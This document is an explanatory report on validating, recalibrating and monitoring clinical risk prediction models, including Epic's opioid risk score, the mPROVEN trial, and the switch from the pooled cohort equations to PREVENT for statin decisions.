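The c-statistic was 0.815, which Hooker and colleagues call excellent, so a patient with the outcome scored higher than a patient without it about four times out of five. But 702,402 patients did not have the outcome, 297 for every one who did. If about 18.5% of them scored higher than the average patient with the outcome, that is about 130,000 people, and the tool flagged only 2,665.

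The c-statistic summarises the ranking at every possible threshold, while clinicians see the result of only one. A rough calculation shows how the two fit together. Suppose that the scores of patients with and without the outcome, on some suitable scale, follow two bell curves of equal width. Then

**Sensitivity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(c) + Φ⁻¹(f))**

Here c is the c-statistic, f is the share of patients without the outcome who are flagged, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. With c = 0.815, the first term is 1.268. Epic's tool flagged 0.353% of patients without the outcome, so the second term is −2.694. The sum is −1.426, which gives a predicted sensitivity of 7.7%. The observed sensitivity was 7.8%, about what one would expect from a model with this c-statistic and such a high threshold.

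The same formula gives an idea of what lower thresholds would do. The first row below is observed and the others are estimates.

| Patients flagged | Cases found | Cases missed | PPV | Flagged patients per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,665 (0.38%) | 185 (7.8%) | 2,177 | 6.9% | 14 |
| 7,048 (1%) | 330 (14%) | 2,030 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 35,238 (5%) | 825 (35%) | 1,540 | 2.3% | 43 |
| 70,476 (10%) | 1,160 (49%) | 1,200 | 1.6% | 61 |

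Flagging 10% of all patients would still miss half the cases. As the threshold drops, more patients must also be flagged to find each additional case. Increasing the share of patients flagged from 5% to 10% would add about 35,000 flags and find 335 more cases, or one for every 105 extra patients flagged.

Other opioid models show a similar trade-off. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict the Risk* (Faysal et al., 2026) describes a model of opioid use disorder built from Florida records and tested at UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh. The c-statistic fell from above 0.87 in Florida to 0.756 at UPMC. There, 8.15% of the patients in the top 1% of scores developed the disorder within three months, compared with 2.52% of those in the top 10%. Flagging the top 10% instead of the top 1% therefore found about three times as many cases but flagged ten times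 as many people.

*Evaluation of an Opioid Overdose Composite Risk Score Cutoff* describes a score that the US military adopted from the veterans' health service. At the military's chosen threshold, the score identified 22 of 95 serious opioid events. A version adjusted for active-duty personnel, with a lower threshold, identified 53, although the c-statistic rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

Epic's score was also poorly calibrated. Hooker and colleagues report that it underestimated risk for the patients who had the outcome. It may also have overestimated risk among flagged patients. According to Filter, clinicians should expect about one in ten of them to have the outcome, but 6.9% did. If the score errs in both directions, no single correction factor would fix both errors.

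### Problems with the outcome

Epic's score predicts both overdose and addiction. People can overdose without being addicted, including some who take their medicine exactly as prescribed, and many people with an addiction never overdose. The appropriate response also differs, because naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose, is useful for anyone at risk of one, while a person with an addiction also needs treatment such as buprenorphine.

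Combining the outcomes excludes everyone already diagnosed with opioid use disorder, because they have already had one of the events the model predicts. Hooker told Filter that she considered this the main problem. A clinic that wants to prevent overdoses would probably start with those patients, and the score gives no estimate for them.

Diagnosis codes are also an incomplete record of who is addicted. Psychiatric News' *Primary Care Professionals See More Opioid Misuse Than They Record* (2026) describes a survey of 1,470 primary care clinicians, which found that they do not always document the misuse they recognise. Some of the 2,480 apparent false alarms may therefore have been patients with unrecorded addiction. Better recording would also add cases among the 702,099 unflagged patients, so the measured sensitivity could rise or fall.

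### Patients missed and patients refused

The validation measured misclassification, but not what clinicians did with the score or whether its use harmed anyone. Nobody knows how many of the 2,177 missed patients a clinician could have helped if the score had flagged them.

Critics also fear that the score could harm flagged patients. Anson writes that a high score may lead a doctor to refuse opioids or drop the patient. Fitzgerald worries that patients could be stigmatized and denied pain treatment. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist quoted by Anson, says that when NarxCare, another company's opioid score, overestimates risk, doctors may cut doses against patients' will, which could increase the risk of overdose. He also thinks that Epic's score could falsely reassure clinicians about patients it doesn't flag.

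These fears are plausible, but the articles give no count of patients denied treatment because of Epic's score. The validation shows that denying treatment would be a bad use of it. If doctors stopped opioids for every flagged patient, about 93 in 100 would lose their treatment even though they were not about to develop the outcome, and the other seven might not benefit either. Offering all 100 naloxone and a conversation about safe use would be much easier to justify. Hooker thinks that even nine false alarms for each true one are too many in practice, but that depends on whether the clinic plans to stop opioids or to offer naloxone and advice.

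Epic did not comment to Filter before publication, and no public response to the study appears to have followed by December 2026.

### A trial of risk flags with treatment advice

The validation was part of a larger project at three health systems, HealthPartners, Geisinger and Essentia. The project's main study was a cluster randomised trial of software that gave clinicians and patients treatment advice. *Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) reports the trial's results for 10,891 patients who had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, a recent overdose or a high risk score.

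Within 30 days, 14.0% of patients in the clinics with the software had an order for addiction medication or a referral for treatment, compared with 9.4% in the others. Naloxone orders rose from 0.7% to 1.4%. The software made no difference to new diagnoses among high-risk patients, or to overdoses or deaths. Since new diagnoses did not increase, most of the extra treatment probably went to people whose addiction was already on record, and a clinic can find those patients without a risk score.

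Getting clinicians to use the software had already proved difficult in a pilot with 55 clinicians. *A pilot study of the functionality and clinician acceptance* (Rossom, Sperl-Hillen and colleagues, 2021) lists high use among the pilot's aims. But the clinicians used the software at only 5% of eligible visits with high-risk patients, according to *Clinic-Randomized Trial of Clinical Decision Support for Opioid Use Disorders* (Bart, Rossom and colleagues, 2023). Some had not noticed the banner, some had no time, and some thought they could already tell who was at risk.

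A hospital can use a risk score to trigger a faster response. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18% reduction in deaths after one health system linked Epic's Deterioration Index to automatic calls for an emergency team. Primary care doctors have no equivalent team to call when they learn that a patient has a 7% risk over the next year.

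### mPROVEN: prompts at the moment of prescribing

A trial at UPMC called mPROVEN tests whether prompts based on an overdose risk score lead to safer prescribing. It uses a different machine-learning model, developed by the research team, which combines many small decision trees. According to the trial's protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026), the software calculates each eligible patient's three-month overdose risk every week. It flags anyone whose score would have been in the top 7.5% of the patients used to train the model. The trial includes only patients who had an opioid prescription in the past year and excludes those with cancer or in hospice care.

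The researchers randomised UPMC's 181 primary care practices to three groups. One provides usual care. In another, clinicians see a flag at the side of the record that does not interrupt them. The third group has the flag and two kinds of prompt:

- If a flagged patient has no naloxone, a prompt appears when the clinician enters any prescription. Naloxone is already selected, so the clinician has to choose not to order it. The clinician can also record that the patient declined, or put the prompt off.
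- Another prompt asks for a short written reason when the clinician starts an opioid for a patient who has had none for a year, exceeds a daily dose equivalent to 50 mg of morphine, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative). The clinician can dismiss it, but it returns at the next eligible visit. A written reason silences it for three months.

The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3, measured four months after the patient's first visit in the study. Patients get one point for having a naloxone prescription, one for an opioid dose below the limit and one for not combining opioids with benzodiazepines. The researchers expected about 90% of usual-care patients to meet the dose criterion and 94% to meet the benzodiazepine criterion, but only 12% to have a naloxone prescription, which they expected the prompts to raise to about 21%. A positive result would therefore mostly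 mean more naloxone orders, and an order counts even if the patient never collects the drug.

More worryingly, the outcome automatically gives anyone with no opioid prescription the points for dose and for benzodiazepines. A doctor could therefore improve a patient's score by abruptly stopping their pain treatment, which is what critics of risk scores fear. The listed outcomes do not include pain, but the researchers will count emergency visits and hospital admissions, which could reveal some of the harm. They will also check whether the prompts changed the care of patients who were not flagged.

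Comparing the flag with usual care tests whether showing clinicians the risk makes a difference, and the prompts test whether clinicians need more than that. The trial cannot show whether machine learning identified patients better than a simple rule would have. For example, a prompt about high doses could appear for every patient on a high dose, without any risk score.

Recruitment began in March 2025 and took 11 weeks to reach the 798 patients in the main analysis. With only about four patients per practice, few clinicians should have seen many alerts. The researchers had planned to measure the outcome after six months, but UPMC changed its record system in September 2025. The trial is too small to detect a difference in overdoses. The team expects results by mid-2027. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (Hong, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a related overdose alert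 that researchers are testing by comparing care before and after its introduction, without a control group.

### Testing a bought model before switching it on

Hooker and colleagues advise health systems to be cautious about using a vendor's model they have not validated on their own patients. Besides validating its model, the mPROVEN team held focus groups and usability sessions with clinicians. It then ran the flags and prompts silently for four months in all of UPMC's primary care practices, then visibly for four months in two of them, before starting the trial.

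A local test can follow much the same order, but the health system should first decide what a clinician should do when the model flags a patient, which outcome that action could prevent, and how many false alarms and missed cases it would accept. It should write these limits down before anyone sees the results, because people who see a c-statistic of 0.815 can easily conclude that a model is good enough.

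The next step is to check the model's inputs against patients' records. This kind of test could have exposed the QRISK fault in SystmOne.

The team can then run the model on old records, using only information available on the date of each score, and see what happened over the following year. This gives early estimates of sensitivity, PPV and calibration. It also lets the team try several thresholds and compare the model with a simple rule, such as flagging everyone above a certain opioid dose. The team also needs to break down the results by patient group. In the UPMC test of the Florida model, a threshold at the top 10% missed a smaller share of cases among adults under 35 than among those 65 or over.

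Testing a model on old records cannot fully replace a silent period, in which the live system calculates and stores scores without showing them to anyone in the clinic. Codes and test results may be added to the record after the dates they carry, so a model that works on completed records may lack some inputs on the day of a visit. A silent period also shows how many alerts each practice would get.

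Testing the score before clinicians see it is also the last chance to measure its accuracy without the score influencing the outcome. Once clinicians see the flags, they may prevent some overdoses, which makes correct flags look like false alarms. They may also look for addiction in flagged patients and diagnose more of it, which makes the score look more accurate than it is.

A silent period has to be long enough for the outcome to occur. Four months suited mPROVEN's three-month model, but with Epic's 12-month score, a health system could only check for technical faults and count alerts in that time. To measure accuracy, it would have to wait another year or rely on old records. It would also need enough patients for a precise estimate. If a system with 50,000 patients had the same rates as in the validation, it would see about 168 cases in a year and flag 189 patients, 13 of them correctly.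 The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 5% to 13%. That is precise enough to show that the tool misses most cases but not to compare patient groups, so smaller systems would need to pool their data.

Running the score silently raises an ethical problem, because a patient may overdose while a correct warning goes unseen. The justification is that nobody yet knows whether the warnings are reliable enough to act on. This justification weakens as results come in, so the health system should decide beforehand when the silent period will end and who will review the findings. In the meantime, clinicians can offer naloxone to patients with obvious risks, such as a high opioid dose or a previous overdose.

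If the score passes, the health system can show it in a random half of its clinics and run it without displaying it in the rest. Bart and colleagues used this design at the three health systems. The software selected patients by the same rules in every clinic but hid its advice in the usual-care clinics, so the researchers could compare the care of similar patients whose clinicians did and did not see the advice.

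## How a model goes out of date: the US heart-risk equations

A model that passes a local test can still become less accurate later. From 2013, American doctors used the pooled cohort equations to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and the estimates turned out to be too high. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, which roughly halves the average predicted risk. Under the old treatment thresholds, millions of people would no longer have qualified for a statin after the switch. US guidelines adopted PREVENT for statin decisions in March 2026 and lowered the thresholds at the same time.

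### Equations from the 1990s

The AHA and the American College of Cardiology introduced the pooled cohort equations. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* reports that researchers fitted them to four community studies with more than 24,000 participants aged 40 to 79. Like QRISK, they are Cox regressions, and they have separate versions by sex and race. The other inputs are age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure treatment, diabetes and smoking. The studies dated from the 1990s, according to *External validation of pooled cohort equations*, and most participants were Black or White. Guidelines recommended a statin for adults aged 40 to 75 with a predicted risk of 7.5% or more.

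Researchers soon found that the equations' predictions were too high. According to *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort*, Ridker and Cook found that they exceeded the observed risk in three large cohorts by 75% to 150%. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* reports that they also overestimated risk among 1.67 million veterans.

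Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues followed 193,885 Kaiser Permanente patients in California for ten years from 2013 (*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, 2025). Among those with a predicted risk of 10% or more under the old equations, the average prediction was 16.8%, but only 8.0% had an event. The old equations were poorly calibrated, but they still ranked patients as well as PREVENT did (c-statistics of 0.725 and 0.723, respectively).

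### PREVENT and 14 million fewer statins

PREVENT's developers built it on 25 data sets with over three million people and tested it on 21 others with a similar total number of people, according to *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic*. PREVENT leaves out race, adds kidney function, body mass index and statin use, and covers people from age 30. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that PREVENT predicted fatal events better than the old equations did in a nationally representative sample.

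Some researchers worried about the likely effect on treatment. In 2024, Diao, Shi and colleagues applied both models to data from a national health survey (*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*). Average predicted risk was 9.0% with the old model and 4.6% with the new one. If the threshold stayed at 7.5%, the number of adults taking a statin or advised to take one would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. They estimated that this, together with a smaller fall in blood pressure treatment, could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

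Statins account for about 77,000 of these events. Only 40.5% of people for whom guidelines recommend a statin take one, so 14.3 million fewer recommendations would mean 5.78 million fewer people on the drug. Their median risk is 5.3% according to PREVENT, and statins lower risk by about a quarter:

**5.78 million × 5.3% × 25% ≈ 77,000**

That is one extra event for every 75 people who go without a statin for ten years. The change would also avoid about 57,800 cases of diabetes, a known side effect of statins. The calculation assumes that PREVENT estimates risk correctly. If these people's true risk were 10.4%, the median according to the old equations, there would be about twice as many extra events.

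Any cut in statin use will cause some extra cardiovascular events, so the dispute is about how small a benefit justifies a daily tablet. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) summarise both positions in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*. One side would concentrate on people at highest risk, because statins have side effects and many people must take one for a single person to benefit. The other cites trials showing a net benefit at ten-year risks as low as 3% to 5%.

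### What guidelines and record systems use in 2026

The 2026 cholesterol guideline largely took the second position. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the guideline recommends a statin at a PREVENT risk of 5% or more and calls one "reasonable" from 3%, after a discussion with the patient. A statin is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3%, if their LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL or their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

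Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, separated the effects of the new model and the new thresholds. For firm statin recommendations, switching to PREVENT removed 10.4 million people and lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% restored 7.4 million, a net loss of 3.0 million. The total including weaker recommendations rose from 86.2 million to 107.0 million, mainly because of the 30-year criterion. CP3, a research centre at the University of Pittsburgh, reports a similar increase of 21.5 million.

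The 30-year criterion relies on PREVENT's least tested estimate. The development data run from 1992 to 2022, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, so the researchers could have followed almost no one for the full 30 years. A 30-year prediction also assumes that disease rates and treatment will stay much the same for three decades, although the old equations became inaccurate within about two decades.

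Practice is still catching up with the guideline. *Hyperlipidemia* (Carter, 2026), a review for family doctors published in November, lists both PREVENT and the pooled cohort equations as calculators to use. Elation Health, which makes record software for primary care, announced in May that it had licensed PREVENT to build into its system. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count of how many record systems have switched to PREVENT.

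Changing only the equations or only the threshold could be worse than changing neither. A clinic that installs PREVENT but leaves its alert at 7.5% will miss many people who now qualify for a statin, and one that lowers the alert to 5% but keeps the old equations will flag too many people. PREVENT also produces several scores, so software has to pair each threshold with the right one. Harris, Bilker and colleagues (2026) note in *The coverage gap in PREVENT* that another 2026 guideline uses a 7.5% threshold for newer diabetes drugs, which applies to PREVENT's score for all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure.

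### PREVENT in incomplete records

PREVENT needs cholesterol and kidney results, which many patients don't have. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT on 406,230 patients of Duke University's health system in North Carolina (*Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*). Only 127,151 (31%) had complete data. For the others, the team replaced each missing value with the median for patients of the same race and sex.

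The missing data hardly affected how well PREVENT ranked patients. The c-statistic for five-year risk was 0.77 for both sexes among patients with complete records, and 0.75 for men and 0.77 for women in the larger group. But PREVENT underestimated risk more in the larger group. Harris and colleagues report that calibration was worst for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and for those from the most deprived areas. PREVENT may underestimate risk by more than the study found, because the study's data could omit heart attacks treated at other hospitals.

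Harris and colleagues argue that better imputation will not solve this, because patients who go untested often have poor access to care and a higher risk than their other data suggest. In the Pittsburgh diabetes calculator, by contrast, a missing blood sugar result was associated with a lower risk, so the right correction depends on why the result is missing. Harris and colleagues want a separate model that picks out patients for prompt testing without needing laboratory results. They accept that it would miss some people with undiagnosed high cholesterol or kidney disease.

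### Four causes of drift

American patients now smoke less and have lower cholesterol than in the 1990s. This alone need not make a model wrong, because smoking and cholesterol are inputs and the scores fall with them. Differences the model does not measure are a bigger problem. A third of the Kaiser patients were Hispanic and 14% were Asian, groups that were barely represented in the original studies.

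The way health data are recorded can change even when patients' health does not. Harris and colleagues report that over 90% of the people in PREVENT's development data came from a commercial database of bills and health records, and warn that this database may miss heart attacks and strokes. Some of the fall in predicted risk may therefore come from counting fewer of them. England's move to a new code dictionary, which affected QRISK2, could instead cause drift by changing the data that go into the model.

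Disease rates can fall even among people with the same recorded risk factors, perhaps because of better diet or cleaner air. The model then overestimates everyone's risk, often by a similar proportion.

The remaining cause is treatment. If doctors give more patients statins after calculating their risk, fewer of those patients will have the predicted heart attack. The Kaiser data allow a rough estimate of this effect. Among patients with an old score of 10% or more, 13.3% of those who never filled a statin prescription had an event, compared with 6.0% of those who did. The old equations predicted about 17% for both groups.

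Statins alone cannot explain a gap of 55%, since they lower risk by only about a quarter. People who take preventive drugs may look after themselves better in other ways. The method also exaggerates the gap, because a patient who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill a prescription beforehand and was more likely to count as untreated.

If statins instead lowered risk by 25% for everyone who filled a prescription (about 73% of this group), the observed 8.0% would correspond to about 9.8% without statins, still far below the predicted 16.8%. Statins would then explain about two points of the nearly nine-point error, and the other causes would have to explain the rest.

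For patients with a PREVENT score of 10% or more, the same calculation gives an untreated risk of about 14.1%, whereas PREVENT predicted 12.0%. PREVENT therefore probably underestimates risk without statins, but by much less than the old equations overestimate it. Lee and colleagues use the patients who never filled a prescription as their standard for untreated risk, so they conclude instead that the old equations come closer to it.

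### Adjusting, refitting or replacing the model

An update can change one number or the whole model. For a Cox model, the simplest changes use the cumulative hazard, H = −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. At low risks, H and p are almost equal. For example, a risk of 10% gives an H of 0.105.

Adjusting the intercept multiplies every patient's hazard by the same factor:

**ln(H_new) = a + ln(H_old)**

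This suits a general rise or fall in disease. Adjusting the slope as well changes how far apart the predictions are:

**ln(H_new) = a + b × ln(H_old)**

If b is below 1, the original predictions were too spread out. With either method, the new risk is 1 − exp(−H_new). The table shows both methods applied to the pooled cohort equations in the Kaiser data. The results are approximate because they are calculated from group averages rather than data from individual patients.

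| Old score | Average prediction | Observed | Intercept adjusted | Intercept and slope adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 8.0% |

Adjusting only the intercept (a = −0.64) gives the right total number of events, but predictions are still too high for the highest-risk group and too low for the lowest-risk group. Adjusting the slope as well (slope 0.79, intercept −1.14) makes the predictions fit all four groups closely.

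These methods need fairly little data. By a rough calculation, 100 events are enough to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted events to within about 20%, and 400 events to within about 10%. For a model with this spread of scores, the same numbers of events give the slope to within about 0.2 and 0.1. At Kaiser's event rate, a clinic would have to follow about 3,000 patients for ten years to see 100 events, so most practices would need to pool their records.

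Refitting keeps the same inputs but estimates all their weights again, along with the baseline hazard H₀:

**H_new = H₀ × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)**

Here each x is an input and each β is its new weight. Refitting the weights helps when, for example, smoking has become more or less important relative to blood pressure. It takes far more data, because each weight needs its own estimate. Only 5.8% of the Kaiser patients smoked, so with 100 events the estimated effect of smoking could be wrong by a factor of more than two in either direction. With all 6,528 events, the margin would be about 11%. A 2018 revision of the pooled cohort equations refitted them to newer data, according to *Comparative performance of pooled cohort equations and Framingham risk scores*.

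Replacing a model allows new inputs, outcomes or methods, as with PREVENT, but it requires a full development study, external validation and new code mappings in every record system. The new model may also need recalibrating. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* reports that in a Chinese cohort the old equations overestimated men's risk by 35%, while PREVENT underestimated it by 29%.

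It makes sense to try the smallest change to a model first. When Hong and colleagues refitted and recalibrated models on Duke's patients, discrimination barely changed and calibration improved only modestly. They advise health systems to check calibration in each patient group before using a threshold to guide treatment, according to AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026).

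### What happens to thresholds and to patients already on treatment

Adjusting the intercept and slope leaves patients in the same order. In the Kaiser example, someone with an old score of 7.5% would have a new score of about 4.1%, so a clinic could lower its threshold to 4.1% and treat the same people.

A refitted or new model ranks patients in a different order, so no threshold can reproduce the old list of eligible patients. Wright and colleagues compared the models in 36,430 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University's clinics who were not taking statins. With PREVENT and a threshold of 7.5%, the number eligible for statins fell by 78%. With a threshold of 3%, it rose by 28% overall and by 33% among White patients, but fell by 5% among Black patients. The old equations had generally given Black patients higher scores because of their race. Removing race answers a serious objection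 to those equations but reduces recommendations for a group that has a higher death rate from heart disease and is already less likely to receive statins.

A new score also raises the question of whether people already on treatment would have qualified for it. Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 5.1 million Americans taking statins would not have qualified for them under PREVENT at the old threshold. Because statins lower cholesterol, a treated patient's current reading is not enough to decide this, as English practices found after the SystmOne fault. Wright and colleagues therefore added the average effect of each patient's statin and dose back to the measured value.

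A statin can still work for someone whose score has fallen. If it reduces risk by a quarter, doctors must treat 44 people with a ten-year risk of 9.0% to prevent one event, or 87 with a risk of 4.6%. Someone who tolerates the drug well may reasonably continue, but side effects are now a stronger reason to stop.

### When treatment makes a correct model look wrong

The recalibration in the table is seriously flawed because nearly half of the Kaiser patients took a statin at some point, so the new scores partly reflect the effects of treatment. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one.

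Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke without treatment. Their doctors prescribe statins to everyone who scores 10% or more, and the statins prevent a quarter of these events. Nine patients have an event instead of 12, so the model seems to overestimate risk by a third. If the developers retrain it on these data without allowing for treatment, similar patients will score 9%. They will then fall below the threshold and get no statin, and 12 in 100 will have an event.

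The next retraining would raise the score to 12% again, and the cycle could continue indefinitely. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show mathematically that repeated updating of this kind can make scores swing between two values or settle at a point where they predict their own effect. In this example, each update gives:

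**New score = 12% × (1 − 0.25 × share treated)**

If the share of patients given statins rises gradually with the score, instead of jumping from none to all at 10%, the score may settle at, for example, 10.5%, with half the patients treated. That is the group's correct average risk, but it is the wrong figure for deciding whether to treat a patient, whose risk is 12% without a statin and 9% with one.

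A model can also do harm while appearing to work well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses predicted survival to decide which cancer patients get a treatment. The hospital withholds the treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worst outlook but would benefit from it. These patients die sooner without it, as the model predicted, and the model's discrimination stays good.

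### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to retrain the model only on untreated patients. But when doctors follow the score, few high-risk patients remain untreated, and those who do are unusual. In the Kaiser data, only about 27% of patients with an old score of 10% or more never filled a statin prescription, and their event rate was probably a poor guide to the rate the other patients would have had without statins.

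Developers can instead include treatment as an input. PREVENT includes whether the patient takes a statin at the time of the calculation, but this does not account for people who start one later. Patient records are also a poor source for estimating how much statins lower risk. Statin use was associated with a 7% lower risk among the veterans and a 55% lower risk among the high-scoring Kaiser patients, while Diao and colleagues used a reduction of about 25%, taken from trials.

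A better approach is to take the drug's effect from trials, as the developers of the Pittsburgh diabetes calculator did. In the example, dividing the observed 9% by 0.75 recovers the original 12%. With real patients, developers must know who took the drug, when they started and how regularly they took it, and must assume that it works as well in ordinary practice as it did in the trials. Lee and colleagues want models that give a patient's risk with and without a statin, and cite several teams working on the methods.

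A health system could also withhold the score for a random group of patients and retrain the model on their data. The score would not affect their treatment, but doctors would still prescribe statins on their own judgement, so the data would not show untreated risk. Observing a ten-year risk would also take ten years, and some patients in the group might miss a drug that would have helped them.

For any of these methods, developers need to know which model version and score the clinician saw and what treatment followed. They can't reconstruct this later if the record system overwrites the old score each time it calculates a new one.

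## Detecting drift and harm in routine use

Researchers needed years of follow-up to show how far the pooled cohort equations overestimated risk. A health system that relies on a model needs to notice problems sooner. However, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after launch.

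Faults can arise in the software, in patients' records, in the way clinicians use the score or in the model itself, and no single check covers all of these. The table lists checks for a primary care model, starting with those that produce results soonest.

| Layer | Time to a result | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and version | Hours | Wrong equation, version or code mapping | A faithful copy of an outdated model |
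| Inputs | Days | Lost laboratory links, changed units, new codes | Changes in disease rates among similar patients |
| Scores and flags | Days to weeks | Sudden changes in workload | Errors that cancel out |
| Clinicians' responses | Weeks | Flags that nobody sees or acts on | Whether the ignored flags were right |
| Calibration and discrimination | Months to years | Scores that no longer match outcomes | A badly chosen outcome |
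| Results by patient group | Longer | Errors hidden in the average | Problems in very small groups |
| Patient outcomes | Longest | Harm or lack of benefit, if there is a comparison group | Rare harms |

### Checks that need no outcomes

The quickest check is the test with fictional patients, which could have exposed the SystmOne fault. A program can run it after every change to the model, the record software or the code dictionary. The system should also save the model version and inputs with every real patient's score, so that the team can later find patients whose scores were wrong.

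Each week, software can record how many patients have no value for each input, how old the latest values are and what the average is. The standardised difference is a useful measure of change. It is the change in the average divided by the input's standard deviation, and a common limit is 0.1. Significance tests work less well in a large system. With 100,000 patients in each period, a change of a hundredth of a standard deviation is statistically significant, although it would hardly affect anyone's score.

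The evidence that inputs give early warning comes mainly from hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four deployed systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Two predicted deterioration and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in acute care, one supported diagnosis in specialist clinics and one used scans. In all four, calibration worsened as more inputs went missing, but had little association with changes in patients' demographics. This evidence is thin because each system had only a short run of monthly figures, and any two things that steadily get worse will appear to be related. However, missing inputs are visible the same day, while outcomes took up to eight weeks to reach the record.

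*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines the Care Assessment Needs score, a logistic regression that the US Veterans Health Administration runs every week for more than five million primary care patients to estimate their chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2020, 19 of the score's inputs, including office visits, telephone consultations and hospital stays, shifted markedly, mostly during the pandemic. Yet when the researchers rebuilt the score without the shifted inputs, its performance declined just as much. A shift in the inputs is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause of a decline in performance.

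Flags are also easy to count. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, cite a hospital sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic. The model was then temporarily out of use. Small counts need caution because they vary by chance. A practice that expects 20 flags a week will usually get between 11 and 29.

Counting flagged patients does not reveal drift if the threshold is a percentile. Several offices in the veterans' service treat the top 10% of scores as high risk, so a tenth of patients are flagged however ill they are. A team monitoring such a score has to track the predicted probabilities instead.

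### What clinicians do with the flags

The record system can log whether a flag appeared, whether anyone opened it, what the clinician ordered, and the clinician's reason for overriding any flag. In the PRISM trial, a count of logins would have shown within weeks that most practices were hardly using the website.

Override rates are a poor guide to a model's accuracy. In the two acute-care systems that Kopanitsa studied, the rate at which clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts had no clear association with worsening calibration. Clinicians see one patient at a time, so they would struggle to notice that the event rate among patients given a 10% risk had fallen to 7%.

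The rate of action can also stay steady while the kind of patient who receives it changes. The veterans' service tracks the share of high-risk patients who have a palliative care visit. Kolla and colleagues found that this share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk patients who had a visit, the proportion who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. The visits may still have helped these patients, since palliative care isn't only for people who are about to die, but managers could no longer interpret the measure as they had before.

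A practice can also review the records of patients who had the outcome the tool predicts. For each new cancer or heart attack, someone notes whether the tool flagged the patient, whether a clinician saw the flag and what happened next. Ten such reviews a year can't measure calibration, but they can reveal a symptom that nobody coded or an alert that went to a doctor on leave.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

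The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio. The expected number of events is the sum of all patients' predicted risks. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 10%, the expected number is 100, and 120 observed events would give a ratio of 1.2.

The ratio of observed to predicted events, calculated roughly from the published averages for the veterans' score, was about 1.0 for the scores of 2016, 2017 and 2018. It was 0.8 for the December 2019 scores, because the average prediction was still 3.9% but only 3.1% of patients had an event by the following March. It was still 0.8 a year later. With some 170,000 events, chance cannot explain a fall of that size, so a routine check could have detected it in spring 2020.

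Most other measures gave less warning. The c-statistic and overall accuracy stayed stable. The PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores, which Kolla and colleagues equate to 18,288 more false positives. The reason is mostly arithmetic:

**PPV = sensitivity × event rate ÷ share of patients flagged**

The share of patients flagged was fixed at 10%, and sensitivity, the share of patients with events who were flagged, hardly changed (48.4% and 47.8%). But the event rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, perhaps because people were avoiding hospitals. The lower event rate alone would have reduced the PPV to about 14.5%.

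The observed-to-expected ratio can look perfect when a model overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others. The calibration slope helps to detect this. It works like the slope used to recalibrate the US heart-risk equations, but the team fits it to the odds of an event among recent patients:

**ln(odds of the event) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)**

The slope, b, should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too spread out. A rolling slope is recalculated every month using, say, the latest 12 months of patients. With a shorter window, the slope responds faster to changes but varies more by chance.

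Kopanitsa tracked both the slope and the c-statistic:

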